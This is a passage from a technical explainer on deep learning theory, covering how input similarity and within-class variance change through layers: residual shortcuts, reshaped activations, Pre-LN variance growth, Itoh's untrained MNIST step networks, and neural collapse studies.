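With w = 0.9 and a ReLU layer as f, two orthogonal inputs reach a similarity of 0.19 × 0.318 = 0.06 after one block, compared with 0.318 without the shortcut. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that residual connections make similarities in random tanh networks converge more slowly, as a power of the depth rather than exponentially. These networks still lose the original similarities eventually, but they keep much of the inputs' arrangement at commonly used depths. In 50-layer ImageNet classifiers without normalisation,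 Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.7% to 75.0% by adding shortcuts with w = 0.9. A standard 50-layer residual network with batch normalisation reached 76.3%.

Shortcuts also have a drawback, which *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) explains by following small changes to the input. Each layer of a plain network flattens some directions of change, so fewer and fewer of them reach the output. A shortcut carries all of them past the layer. The weaker the block's own contribution f(h) is relative to the shortcut, the more directions reach the output, but the network then behaves more like a collection of shallow networks whose outputs are added together, and less like one deep network in which each layer builds on the last.

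### Reshaped activation functions

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a slope s between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Zhang and colleagues give its effect on similarity as

new c = c + k(sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, with k = (1 − s)²/(1 + s²)

A slope of 0 gives the ReLU rule, and a slope of 1 gives a linear layer, which leaves c unchanged. Between these values, a larger slope makes each layer pull inputs together less. For 96 layers, Crinit uses a slope of 0.74, which gives two orthogonal inputs a similarity of only 0.014 after one layer. The formula matches the one for a residual network with ReLU blocks if w² = 2s/(1 + s²), so the two remedies have the same effect on similarities at initialisation.

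Zhang and colleagues choose the slope to suit the network's depth, so that two orthogonal inputs have a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95 at the last layer. With stochastic gradient descent, this raised the accuracy of their 101-layer classifier without shortcuts or normalisation from 41.6% to 70.0%, compared with 77.9% for a standard residual network. With K-FAC, an optimiser that also estimates how the error surface curves, the plain ReLU network already reached 71.8%, and the chosen slope added only 2.4 points. The information needed to classify the photographs must therefore have been recoverable in the ReLU network too. The initial alignment of its hidden vectors mainly made that information hard for a simple optimiser to use.

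### When hidden variance grows with depth

Deep language models have the opposite problem. Most use an arrangement called Pre-LN, which normalises each block's input and then adds the block's output to the residual stream, the running sum that the shortcuts carry through the network. Normalisation keeps the blocks' outputs similar in size, while the stream keeps growing. If every block added an independent vector of variance 1, the stream would have a variance of about 100 after a hundred blocks, and one more block would change its direction by less than 6°.

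Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, report that in a model with 130 million parameters, the variance (S, the spread of the components within a vector, not V) in the last layer rose to about 175 during training. They also removed layers one at a time from larger Pre-LN models, such as Qwen3 and LLaMA2, and tested the models on general knowledge questions. For most layers beyond the 18th, removal made little difference. In DeepSeek-7B, the vectors of neighbouring late layers were less than 36° apart, so the late layers pass on their input with little change.

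The position of the normalisation seems to matter. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in that position. The model that normalised after each addition (Post-LN) depended heavily on its late layers, while the Pre-LN model depended on them very little. But Post-LN failed to train at 250 million parameters and above. Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps Pre-LN and multiplies the normalised vector at layer l by 1/√l. It held the last layer's variance to about 25 and lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 26.73 to 25.76 in the 130-million-parameter model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model.

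Their own comparisons cast some doubt on variance as the cause. Starting the small model with smaller weights in some layers lowered its perplexity to 26.04, about 70% of the gain from LayerNorm Scaling, although the variance in the deep layers still grew substantially during training. Much of the benefit can therefore come without controlling the variance. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

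## An experiment on untrained networks reading handwritten digits

Itoh's networks are untrained and have no normalisation or shortcuts, so nothing offsets the effect of the random layers on their inputs. Itoh wanted to know how much information such a network can pass on by itself, because biological nervous systems do not seem to learn by the optimisation methods used to train artificial networks.

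The inputs are the MNIST digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, which Itoh scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every layer, including the output layer, also has 784 units. The networks have 0 to 15 hidden layers, and all hidden units are step units. Itoh drew the weights uniformly between −1/28 and 1/28 (28 is the square root of 784) and never changed them. A network with no hidden layers has no activation function, as Itoh notes, so its outputs are weighted sums of the pixels.

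The network has 784 outputs instead of ten, so it needs a separate rule for turning an output vector into a digit. Itoh passed all the training images through the network and averaged the output vectors for each digit, which gave ten class means. This is the only step that uses the training labels. A test image gets the label of the class mean nearest to its output vector in Euclidean distance.

### Accuracy and variance at each depth

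With zero, one or two hidden layers, accuracy was about 80%. It fell as Itoh added layers. With up to about ten hidden layers it stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and with fifteen it was close to 10%. Itoh also counted how often the correct digit's class mean was among the three nearest. For the shallow networks, this happened on about 95% of the test images, compared with 30% for guessing.

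Itoh ran the same procedure on the raw pixels, without a network, and again got about 80%. The shallow networks therefore preserved the information the class-mean rule can use but added nothing to it. This is almost guaranteed for the network without hidden layers, because a random linear map to 784 outputs changes squared distances by only about 5% relative to one another. The rule itself also limits accuracy to about 80%, because it reduces each digit to one average shape. *Improving the accuracy of nearest-neighbor classification using principled construction and stochastic sampling* (2018) reports an error rate of only about 2.8% from comparing each test image with every training image by cosine similarity.

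To explain the fall in accuracy, Itoh computed the average variance of the output vectors at each depth. The variance was lowest with no hidden layers and highest with one. It fell by about 0.015 with the second layer and kept falling until about ten, where it levelled off near 0.035. Itoh concluded that hidden layers smooth the data and that the lost variance may have contained the features needed to recognise the digits.

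Itoh noticed two results that did not fit this reading well. The variance was lowest without hidden layers, where accuracy was highest, and Itoh attributed this to the missing activation function. The second hidden layer also lowered the variance without lowering the accuracy. Itoh suggested that simple variance calculations might miss some features, or that the class-mean rule might be unable to exceed 80% accuracy.

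### How a layer of step units changes similarity

The theory of wide random networks can predict the variance at every depth from Itoh's settings. The calculation below starts from a separate rule for step units and is not part of Itoh's study.

A step unit without a bias outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Its weights therefore define a flat boundary through the origin, and inputs on one side switch the unit on. The unit gives two inputs different outputs only if the boundary runs between them. If the boundary's orientation is random, this happens with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. For example, two inputs at right angles get different outputs from half the units.

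For any one input, half the units output 1 on average. The fraction of units that output 1 for both inputs is therefore (1 − θ/π)/2. Dividing by the average squared activation, which is 1/2, gives the similarity of the new hidden vectors:

new c = 1 − θ/π = 1 − arccos(c)/π

Cho and Saul derived this rule in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009) for infinitely wide layers with Gaussian weights, and applied it layer after layer. Itoh's weights are uniform, but each unit adds up hundreds of weighted inputs, so the sums are still close to Gaussian.

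Repeating the rule moves every pair of distinct inputs towards c* = 0.79, an angle of about 38°, where their two hidden vectors differ in 21% of the units (about 165 of 784). The slope of the rule is 1/(π√(1 − c²)), which is 0.52 at c*. Each layer therefore removes almost half of the remaining deviation from c*, and the depth scale is about 1.5 layers.

The slope at c = 1 is infinite, so a tiny difference grows quickly. Two inputs 1° apart are 6° apart after one layer, 15° after two and 23° after three. Cho and Saul (2011) show in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* that, for nearby inputs, the squared distance between the new vectors grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs instead of its square. Step networks are thus in the chaotic phase, even though Itoh describes their outputs as smoothed. Inputs more than 38° apart move closer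 together, and most pairs of MNIST digits start farther apart than that.

No choice of weight variance can change this. Multiplying all the weights of a hidden layer by 10 leaves the sign of every sum unchanged, so the units output exactly what they did before. A step network without biases therefore can't be tuned towards the edge of chaos as a tanh network can. Combette and colleagues found a critical point at which similarities survive, but their analysis assumes a differentiable activation function, so it doesn't apply to step units.

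### The predicted output variance

A weight drawn uniformly between −1/28 and 1/28 has a variance of (1/28)²/3 = 1/2352. Each output unit adds up 784 weighted activations, so the variance of the outputs across inputs is on average

V = (784/2352) × (average variance of the incoming activations) = 1/3 × (average variance of the incoming activations)

For a layer of step units, the average variance across inputs is the average squared activation, 1/2, minus the average product of the activations for two different inputs, c/2. With at least one hidden layer, this gives

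V = (1 − c)/6

where c is the average similarity of the last hidden layer's vectors.

Without hidden layers, the incoming activations are the pixels. Over the MNIST training images, they have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, as code posted in the forum thread *MNIST mean and std* confirms. Their mean square is 0.3081² + 0.1307² = 0.112. The standard deviation includes both the variation between images and the difference between the bright centre and dark border that almost all the images share. The variance of each pixel across images, averaged over the 784 pixels, is only about 0.067. Dividing this by 3 gives V = 0.022.

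The same figures give the starting similarity. The mean square of the average image is 0.112 − 0.067 = 0.045, so the average similarity of two digits is about 0.045/0.112 = 0.40. *Lateral predictive coding revisited* (2022) also found that similarities between MNIST images cluster at clearly positive values and shift close to zero once the average image is subtracted.

Starting from 0.40, the rule for step units gives:

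| Hidden layers | Similarity c | Predicted V | Variance reported by Itoh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.022 | lowest of all depths |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.062 | highest |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.047 | about 0.015 lower than with one |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.041 | still falling |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.037 | still falling |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.035 | about 0.035 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.035 | about 0.035 |

The predicted drop from one hidden layer to two is 0.014, and the reported drop is about 0.015. The plateau is an even stricter test because it depends only on the range of the output weights and the fixed point of the rule, not on the digits. The calculation has no free parameters.

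The comparison also indicates that Itoh measured the variance across inputs, V, rather than the spread of the components inside one output vector, S. In every network with a hidden layer, S would be 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.167, almost five times the reported plateau, and it would not fall between one layer and ten as the reported variance does. Step units in the output layer would not fit the results either, since the variance would then level off at 0.105 and be highest with no hidden layers, where the reported variance is lowest.

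The paper doesn't mention biases, but they would hardly matter. Itoh used the software library PyTorch with its default range for the weights, and PyTorch draws biases from the same range by default. A bias adds the same constant to an output for every image, so it cannot affect V directly. In the hidden layers, biases of that size would account for about 1% of the variance of the sums in the first layer and 0.3% in later ones. Including them would change the predictions by less than the rounding in the table, or only slightly more.

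The calculation also applies the rule to the average similarity, although similarity varies from pair to pair. A standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs would lower the prediction for one hidden layer by about half a per cent. A wrong starting value would matter somewhat more, but only in the first few layers. Starting from 0.35 or 0.45 instead of 0.40 changes the prediction for one hidden layer to 0.064 or 0.059 and leaves the plateau the same.

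### Why accuracy falls to chance

The class-mean rule works when an image is more similar to images of the same digit than to images of other digits. Suppose two images of the same digit have a similarity of 0.5 and two images of different digits have a similarity of 0.4. One layer of step units changes these to 0.667 and 0.631, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.036. The gap is 0.015 after two layers, 0.0017 after five, and 0.00006 after ten. It shrinks by more than a factor of 0.52 per layer would predict, because a layer's output similarity changes less with its input similarity at the values where the images start.

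A network with 784 units per layer can't reproduce such small differences reliably, because the random fluctuations from finite width are on the order of 1/√784 ≈ 0.036. For two vectors expected to differ in 21% of their units, the standard deviation of that fraction is about 0.015, as large as the whole gap after two layers.

Class means reduce this variation because each one averages about 6,000 training images. If the random deviations were independent across images, averaging would reduce them to about 0.0002, and the gap would stay above that level until about eight hidden layers. But they are not independent, because all the images pass through the same weights and images of the same digit resemble each other, so the gap should disappear into the random variation somewhere between two and eight layers, with some traces left a little deeper. Accuracy in Itoh's experiment began to fall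 after two hidden layers and was still slightly above chance at about ten, which roughly fits this estimate. By fifteen layers the gap is about 0.000002, far too small to detect even after averaging.

Although accuracy is at chance, the images are still distinguishable, since two digits differ in about 165 units of the last hidden layer. As in other deep networks in the chaotic phase, however, these differences no longer reflect which images were similar.

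Cho and Saul found a similar problem with support vector machines, classifiers that work from the similarities between pairs of examples. They replaced the usual similarity measure with the one that an infinitely wide random network of up to six layers would produce. The deep versions performed well only if all the layers after the first used ReLU units. Cho and Saul had no formal explanation but suspected that later step layers discard too much information about the size of their inputs. The rapid convergence to c* offers another reason, since each further step layer would make the similarities between different pairs more uniform.

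Depth alone did not increase errors in Cho and Saul's experiments. When classifying rectangles as tall or wide, their error rate was 13.08% with a single step layer and 6.76% after they added five ReLU layers. These classifiers used exact similarities, without the random variation of a finite network, and learned from the labels which examples to rely on. The results therefore show what information the similarities still contain, not what Itoh's simple rule could extract from a real network.

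### Where variance and accuracy part ways

The variance of the output vectors is lowest in the network without hidden layers, where accuracy is about 80%. At fifteen layers it is more than 50% higher, and accuracy is at chance. Past ten layers the variance stays constant because the similarities have stopped changing, and it would reach the same value for any large collection of distinct images. In these networks, then, the variance does not measure how much information about the digits remains.

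V is low without hidden layers because of a difference in scale. MNIST images are mostly black, so the mean square of a pixel is only 0.112, while step units have a mean square of 0.5 because they output 1 in half of the cases. The first hidden layer makes the images more alike, but it also raises the mean square more than fourfold, and this second effect is larger, so V rises. Dividing V by the mean square of the outputs removes the difference in scale and leaves 1 − c, which is 0.60 without hidden layers, 0.37 with one and 0.21 on the plateau.

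This normalised variance and the gap between same-digit and different-digit pairs fall at very different rates, though both fall steadily with depth, which explains why smoothing looks like the cause of the falling accuracy. Between five and ten hidden layers, 1 − c drops by about 4%, while the gap shrinks to about a twenty-seventh of its size. The variance has nearly stopped changing by the time most of the loss in accuracy, or at least the later part of it, occurs.

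ReLU networks show the opposite combination. The table shows the results of applying the infinite-width rules for both kinds of unit to the same two pairs of images. The same-digit pair starts with a similarity of 0.5, and the different-digit pair starts at 0.4. The "gap" is the difference between the two pairs' similarities, and the value of 1 − c is for the different-digit pair.

| Hidden layers | Step units, 1 − c | Step units, gap | ReLU units, 1 − c | ReLU units, gap |
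|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.015 | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.0017 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.00006 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.000002 | 0.07 | 0.0035 |

After fifteen layers, the ReLU network has only a third of the step network's normalised variance, so by that measure it has smoothed away more of its input. But its gap in similarity between same-digit pairs and other pairs is about 1,500 times as large, so it has kept far more of the input's grouping by digit.

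Finite width weakens this contrast. By Jakub and Nica's formula, 1 − c for a given pair should vary by roughly a quarter between ReLU networks of this width and depth, while the gap is only about 5% of 1 − c. Much of that variation is probably shared by all the pairs in a network and would not affect their order, but finding out how much requires an experiment.

### Missing controls and further tests

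Itoh has already run untrained ReLU networks with the class-mean rule. In a November 2024 follow-up, Itoh compared them with networks trained by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The untrained networks were more accurate than the trained ones when there were three or more hidden layers. The follow-up does not report the untrained networks' output variance, so it can't show whether they stay accurate as that variance falls.

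In another part of the follow-up, Itoh trained ten ReLU networks by the Hebbian rule, one for each digit, and assigned each test image to the network whose output vector was longest. With fourteen hidden layers, this method was still right about 30% of the time, three times the rate of guessing. But the weights and the decision rule both differ from those in the first study, so the result shows only that fourteen random-looking ReLU layers can preserve some information about the digit.

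The August study lacks several controls that would separate variance from information. It does not divide the variance by the overall size of the outputs or separate the variance within each digit from the variance between digits. It also uses only one decision rule. A linear classifier trained on the same output vectors could show whether the deep layers still contain digit information that the class means do not capture. The paper also does not mention repeating the experiment with different random weights. The predicted plateau should vary by a few per cent between networks, and the accuracy at middle depths may vary more.

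Feeding the same networks images of clothing or random noise would test the calculation. If it is right, the variance will again level off near 0.035, although the inputs contain no digits. Doubling the output weights should raise the plateau to 0.14 without changing any predicted labels, because all the distances would double.

Widening the layers would also test whether lost variance causes the errors. Making them four times as wide should leave the variance curve unchanged but halve the random variation in the similarities. Since the gap between the pairs shrinks by about half in each layer, the wider network should remain accurate for about one more layer. If lost variance caused the errors, the extra width would not improve accuracy.

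## Variation within and between classes in trained classifiers

Itoh's networks kept their random weights, but training adapts the weights to the labels. So in a trained classifier, the variance across inputs, V, can fall while the label becomes easier to decode.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dataset consists of four cats and four dogs. Unit 1 outputs 6 or 4 for a cat and 2 or 0 for a dog. Unit 2 outputs 9 or 1 for either animal. The cats' hidden vectors are (6, 9), (6, 1), (4, 9) and (4, 1), and the dogs' are (2, 9), (2, 1), (0, 9) and (0, 1). The class means are (5, 5) and (1, 5). V is 10.5, of which 8.5 is within-class variance (W) and 2 is between-class variance (B).

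Two different later layers could both reduce V to about 2.1. In a "tightened" layer, the class means stay where they are and every animal moves to a tenth of its former distance from its class mean. In a "merged" layer, the class means move to (3.1, 5) and (2.9, 5), while the spread within each class stays the same in unit 1 and shrinks in unit 2. Choosing the nearest class mean gives the right label for every animal in the tightened layer but only half the animals in the merged layer.

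The standard measure that tells these layers apart is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where C is now the number of classes, Σ_W the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors around their own class means, and Σ_B the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions in which the class means differ. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist, because C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. Some researchers use a simpler trace ratio, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which equals W/B.

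In the early layer, Σ_W is diagonal with entries 1 and 16, and Σ_B is diagonal with entries 4 and 0. The pseudoinverse of Σ_B is diagonal with entries 1/4 and 0, so NC1 is (1 × 1/4)/2 = 0.125. The trace ratio is 17/4 = 4.25.

| Layer | V | W | B | Trace ratio | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.125 |
| Later, tightened | 2.085 | 0.085 | 2 | 0.0425 | 0.00125 |
| Later, merged | 2.085 | 2.08 | 0.005 | 416 | 50 |

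Rescaling the whole layer changes neither measure. The trace ratio includes the variation in unit 2, which has nothing to do with the label, while NC1 counts only variation along the directions that separate the class means. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for brightness and one for the label, the trace ratio is 100 but NC1 is 0, which fits the fact that every label can be read from the label unit.

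NC1 can still be high in a layer that has kept the label. If unit 1 outputs the label (2 or 0) plus the brightness, and unit 2 outputs the brightness alone, NC1 is 50. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives every label exactly, and a linear probe could learn to do this. NC1 can also be zero without any separation between classes. If the class means coincide exactly, the pseudoinverse is zero and so is NC1, the same value as for perfect separation. Reporting B alongside NC1 distinguishes the two cases.

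### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues introduced NC1 to describe what happens when image classifiers keep training after they stop making errors on the training examples. The loss can still fall at that point because it also depends on how confident the network is. They trained 480 models from three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and kept the learning rate with the lowest test error for each combination.

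In the last hidden layer, the vectors of each class moved closer to their class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean. The angles between them became equal and as wide as possible, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or about 96° for ten classes. The weights of the output layer lined up with the class means, and the network's decisions came to match those of the nearest-class-mean rule, which Itoh applied to untrained networks. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

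Even after a complete collapse, V stays above zero because it then equals B. The collapse does limit the layer's numerical rank, since ten class means vary in only nine directions.

### Equal steps through the layers

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how a network gets there. Their measure, D = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), is NC1 without the division by C. They found that each layer multiplies it by about the same factor:

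D after l layers ≈ ρ^l × D of the input, with ρ between 0 and 1

The main experiments used ReLU networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, with 100 units per layer and batch normalisation. Each network trained for 600 passes through 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Across three training algorithms and the three depths, the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In the 20-layer network trained with the Adam optimiser, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. At that rate, 19 layers reduce D to about 2% of its value for the raw images.

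Training produces this pattern. In an untrained network, D could rise from layer to layer. The early layers learned to reduce D first, and the later ones caught up. In a 20-layer network, the equal steps appeared after about 100 passes, but D in the last hidden layer kept falling until after 400.

More layers did not always separate the classes better. The 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones, and networks with 6 layers gave the lowest D for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. Networks with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly.

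He and Su also found the pattern in several convolutional networks, and in shallow residual networks when they counted each block as one step. It was less clear in an 18-layer residual network, and in plain convolutional networks it appeared only when depth, filter size and other settings were carefully balanced. It was absent from BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Without batch normalisation, feedforward networks were hard to train, and the pattern was often unclear even when training succeeded.

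The near-perfect correlations are also partly due to selection. For each network, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the one whose results fit the law best. A curve that falls steadily can also easily produce a correlation near −1. When He and Su trained the two halves of a 20-layer network separately, the steps were visibly uneven, but the correlation was still −0.971.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found a different pattern when they trained a fully connected network with layers of 4,096 units and two convolutional networks on five image datasets. In most of these, NC1 fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. The later layers had stopped tightening the classes but kept separating them by widening the angles between the class means. On simple datasets such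 as MNIST, choosing the nearest class mean in an early layer already gave the same label as the full network, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the labels matched only after nearly all the layers.

### Deep linear networks

Adding layers to a network without activation functions does not expand what it can compute, but its hidden layers can still each contribute to separating the classes. The mathematics of these networks is simple enough that we can work out how they do so.

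A linear layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. If every layer scales the directions that separate the classes by a and the remaining directions by b, the trace ratio changes by a factor of (b/a)² per layer. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it falls to a quarter of its previous value at each layer, provided that each layer stretches the same directions as the last.

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, gave conditions under which training produces this arrangement. The weights start as rotations scaled by a small number ε. Training changes each weight matrix in at most 2C directions and leaves it multiplying the others by ε. If the trained network fits every label exactly and neighbouring layers stay balanced, the trace ratio satisfies

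ratio after the next layer / ratio before it ≤ 2(√C + 1) ε²

With five classes and an ε of 0.1, for example, the right-hand side is 0.065. This is an upper limit on each layer's factor, so the theorem guarantees decay at least this fast, but the steps need not be equal.

In the experiments, the decay was close to geometric in linear and ReLU networks of 6 to 10 layers. The theorem does not explain this result, because the networks started from ε = 0.5 and the theorem requires ε to be below 0.39 for five classes. At ε = 0.5 the limit would be 1.6, which does not guarantee that the ratio falls.

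The theorem also assumes that the training inputs are all orthogonal, so two cat images are no more alike than a cat image and a dog image, and the network has to learn each label separately. The result describes how layers can divide the task of fitting labels, but it gives no reason to expect the network to map a new cat image close to the others.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the factor itself, for networks with Gaussian starting weights and finite width. They assume that all pairs of inputs from the same class are equally similar, and that all pairs from different classes are too. Their theory predicts the most probable similarities in each hidden layer after training. For a network with L hidden layers of n units each, the trace ratio falls by

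t_W / t_B, with t_W = 1 − C/n and t_B = 1 + (r − C)/n

in every layer. Here t_W and t_B are the factors by which a layer changes the within-class and between-class parts, apart from a scale that they share. The positive number r depends on the data, the starting weights and the size of the network. The factor is roughly 1 − r/n, so each layer of a wide network tightens the classes only slightly.

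In wide networks, the total reduction depends on depth and width only through their ratio τ = L/n:

final ratio / input ratio ≈ e^(−w), where w · e^w = μτ · e^(Cτ)

and μ is a constant set by the data and the starting weights. With five classes, μ = 20 and 16 layers of 256 units, τ is 0.0625 and w is 0.78. The trace ratio falls to 46% of its input value, or by a little under 5% per layer. Doubling both depth and width gives the same result, but doubling only the width leaves 63%.

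The reduction disappears as width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, which agrees with Helias and colleagues' point about infinitely wide networks. Depth relative to width also determined how quickly inputs aligned in Jakub and Nica's random ReLU networks, but there random fluctuations drew all inputs together regardless of class.

Gawade and colleagues compared the formula with linear networks they trained on random data with a noisy form of gradient descent. The trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers and by the predicted factor in later layers. In a nonlinear network, which required an approximate version of the theory, the deeper layers collapsed more strongly than predicted.

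### Springs, friction and uneven steps

Many nonlinear networks separate classes more in some layers than in others. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, tested what determines how much each layer contributes. They trained networks on MNIST and measured each layer's contribution by how much it reduced the logarithm of the trace ratio. To vary the nonlinearity, they used leaky ReLU units with slopes from 1 (linear) down to 0 (ordinary ReLU). They varied the training noise through the learning rate, the batch size, dropout, and random errors in the labels and inputs.

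The deep layers contributed most when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, while the early layers contributed most when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. In a band of settings between these extremes, all layers contributed about equally. All four sources of noise had the same effect.

Shi and colleagues explain this by analogy with a row of blocks joined by springs. The left end is fixed and a force pulls the right end. Each spring stands for a layer, and the length by which it stretches stands for the layer's contribution. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. Friction under each block absorbs part of the pull, so the springs farther left stretch less. In equilibrium, each spring stretches more than its left neighbour by

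μ / k

where μ is now the friction against movement to the right and k the stiffness of the springs. With seven blocks, eight springs, a total extension of 8 and μ/k = 0.2, the extensions run from 0.3 at the left end to 1.7 at the right.

Noise corresponds to shaking the blocks, which reduces the effective friction and evens out the springs. If friction is greater for movement to the left than to the right, strong shaking reverses the order of stretching, so the springs on the left stretch most. Friction stands for how nonlinear units weaken the gradients that reach the early layers. The greater friction to the left stands for noise that accumulates through the network and is worst in the deepest layers.

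The theory is an analogy, and its equations do not follow from those of a neural network, but it may explain how the earlier findings fit together. On this account, He and Su chose the amount of noise that balances the nonlinearity when they chose the learning rate that gives the straightest line. Parker and colleagues did not select for a straight line, and their early layers contributed most of the tightening, as the theory would predict for noisier training. Nobody has tested this explanation on their networks, and the two groups also used different widths and amounts of data.

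Test accuracy was highest where the layers contributed equally to separating the classes. In a convolutional network whose deep layers did most of the separating, adding noise evened out the contributions and raised accuracy. But dropout and smaller batches can improve accuracy for other reasons, so equal contributions may be a sign of well-chosen training settings rather than the cause of the improvement.

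### Falling NC1 and silent units

*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, November 2026) shows how much NC1 can leave out. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets, with ten random starts for each. They followed Parker and colleagues' design and, like them, measured everything on the training images.

Besides NC1, they examined how the units of a layer vary together. For each class, they calculated the correlation between every pair of units over the images of that class. They ignored the signs and kept only the strongest correlations needed to connect all the units without forming a loop. The sorted list of these correlations summarises the layer's behaviour for the class. To test how stable this summary is, they split each class at random into two halves and averaged the squared differences between the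 halves' lists.

In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell by a factor of hundreds to tens of thousands, while the difference between the halves of a class grew:

| Dataset | NC1, untrained → trained | Growth in the difference between halves | Units dead for a class, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 81-fold | 19% → 26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 242-fold | 21% → 29% |
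| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 61-fold | 14% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 14-fold | 20% → 56% |

The CIFAR-100 row is surprising because Parker and colleagues had found no significant fall in within-class variability on that dataset. The network design was the same, so their different result may have come from training details.

The two trends are compatible because NC1 depends on the size of the deviations from the class mean and correlations do not. If every deviation shrank to a thousandth of its size, NC1 would fall to a millionth of its value and every correlation would stay the same. The growing difference means the small deviations left after training have a less stable pattern than the larger deviations did before training.

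Dead units, which output 0 for every training image of a class, are part of the explanation. Their share first fell to between 3% and 14%, then rose to between 24% and 56% late in training. Most were dead for only some classes. On CIFAR-100, all but one of the 4,096 units were dead for at least one class and active for another.

A dead unit has no variance within the class, so its correlations are undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set them to zero. When they kept only the units that were dead for fewer than 20% of the classes, the difference between halves still grew 47-fold to 217-fold on the three datasets with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, only 161 units remained, too few for a reliable check. This filter does not remove units that respond to only a few images in a class. Their correlations could depend heavily on which half those images fall into, so these units may account for some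 of the remaining growth.

The study used one random split per network, one loss function and only ReLU units. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto do not claim that collapse causes the changes in correlation. Testing activation functions that never output exactly zero would help to separate the two.

Dead units also affect how to interpret NC1. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for every dog and around 2 for every cat. It lowers NC1 because it helps separate the two classes and adds nothing to the variance among dogs. It can't distinguish one dog in the training set from another, though it may still distinguish one cat from another. NC1 hides this difference between the classes because it combines all classes into one number. Reporting the within-class variance and the share of dead units for each class would reveal it.

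### Useful compression or lost detail

A classifier can discard the differences between one cat and another and still label both correctly. If the hidden vectors within each class are close together and the classes are far apart, a small disturbance to a vector is unlikely to change the label. The information bottleneck, a theory of learning as compression, is also based on the idea that good representations discard what the label doesn't require. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause errors) improved during collapse, and they regard these improvements as benefits of collapse.

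Test performance can improve as within-class variation collapses without the collapse causing the improvement. Much of the early theory could not settle whether it does, because it treated the last hidden vectors as free variables that training could place anywhere. This left out the inputs, so there was no test error to calculate. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, included the inputs. They proved that in a particular three-layer network, any point on the loss surface with a small training error and a small gradient has a low ratio of within-class to total variance, and that training reaches such points. For data with well-separated classes, the test error also approaches zero. This shows that collapse and good performance on new data can occur together on an easy dataset, but not that one produces the other.

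Deliberately changing the within-class variance gives more direct evidence. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that a standard 50-layer network gets every test photograph right in its best ImageNet class and only 16% in its worst. The harder classes had more widely spread hidden vectors. Their method penalizes spread within a class and requires a larger margin for classes that are more spread out. It raised accuracy on both hard and easy classes across seven datasets. Because the method combines two changes, the overall gain does not show how much reducing the spread contributes on its own.

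Zhu and colleagues also report that within-class variance does not vanish on ImageNet, whereas Papyan and colleagues included ImageNet among their examples of collapse. The length of training may explain the difference. Papyan and colleagues kept training after their networks classified 99.6% of the training photographs correctly, and ordinary ImageNet training usually stops well before that point.

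Collapse on the training images can coexist with poor results on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training data but reports that it does not appear on test data for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. He and Su found that their law holds only approximately on test images.

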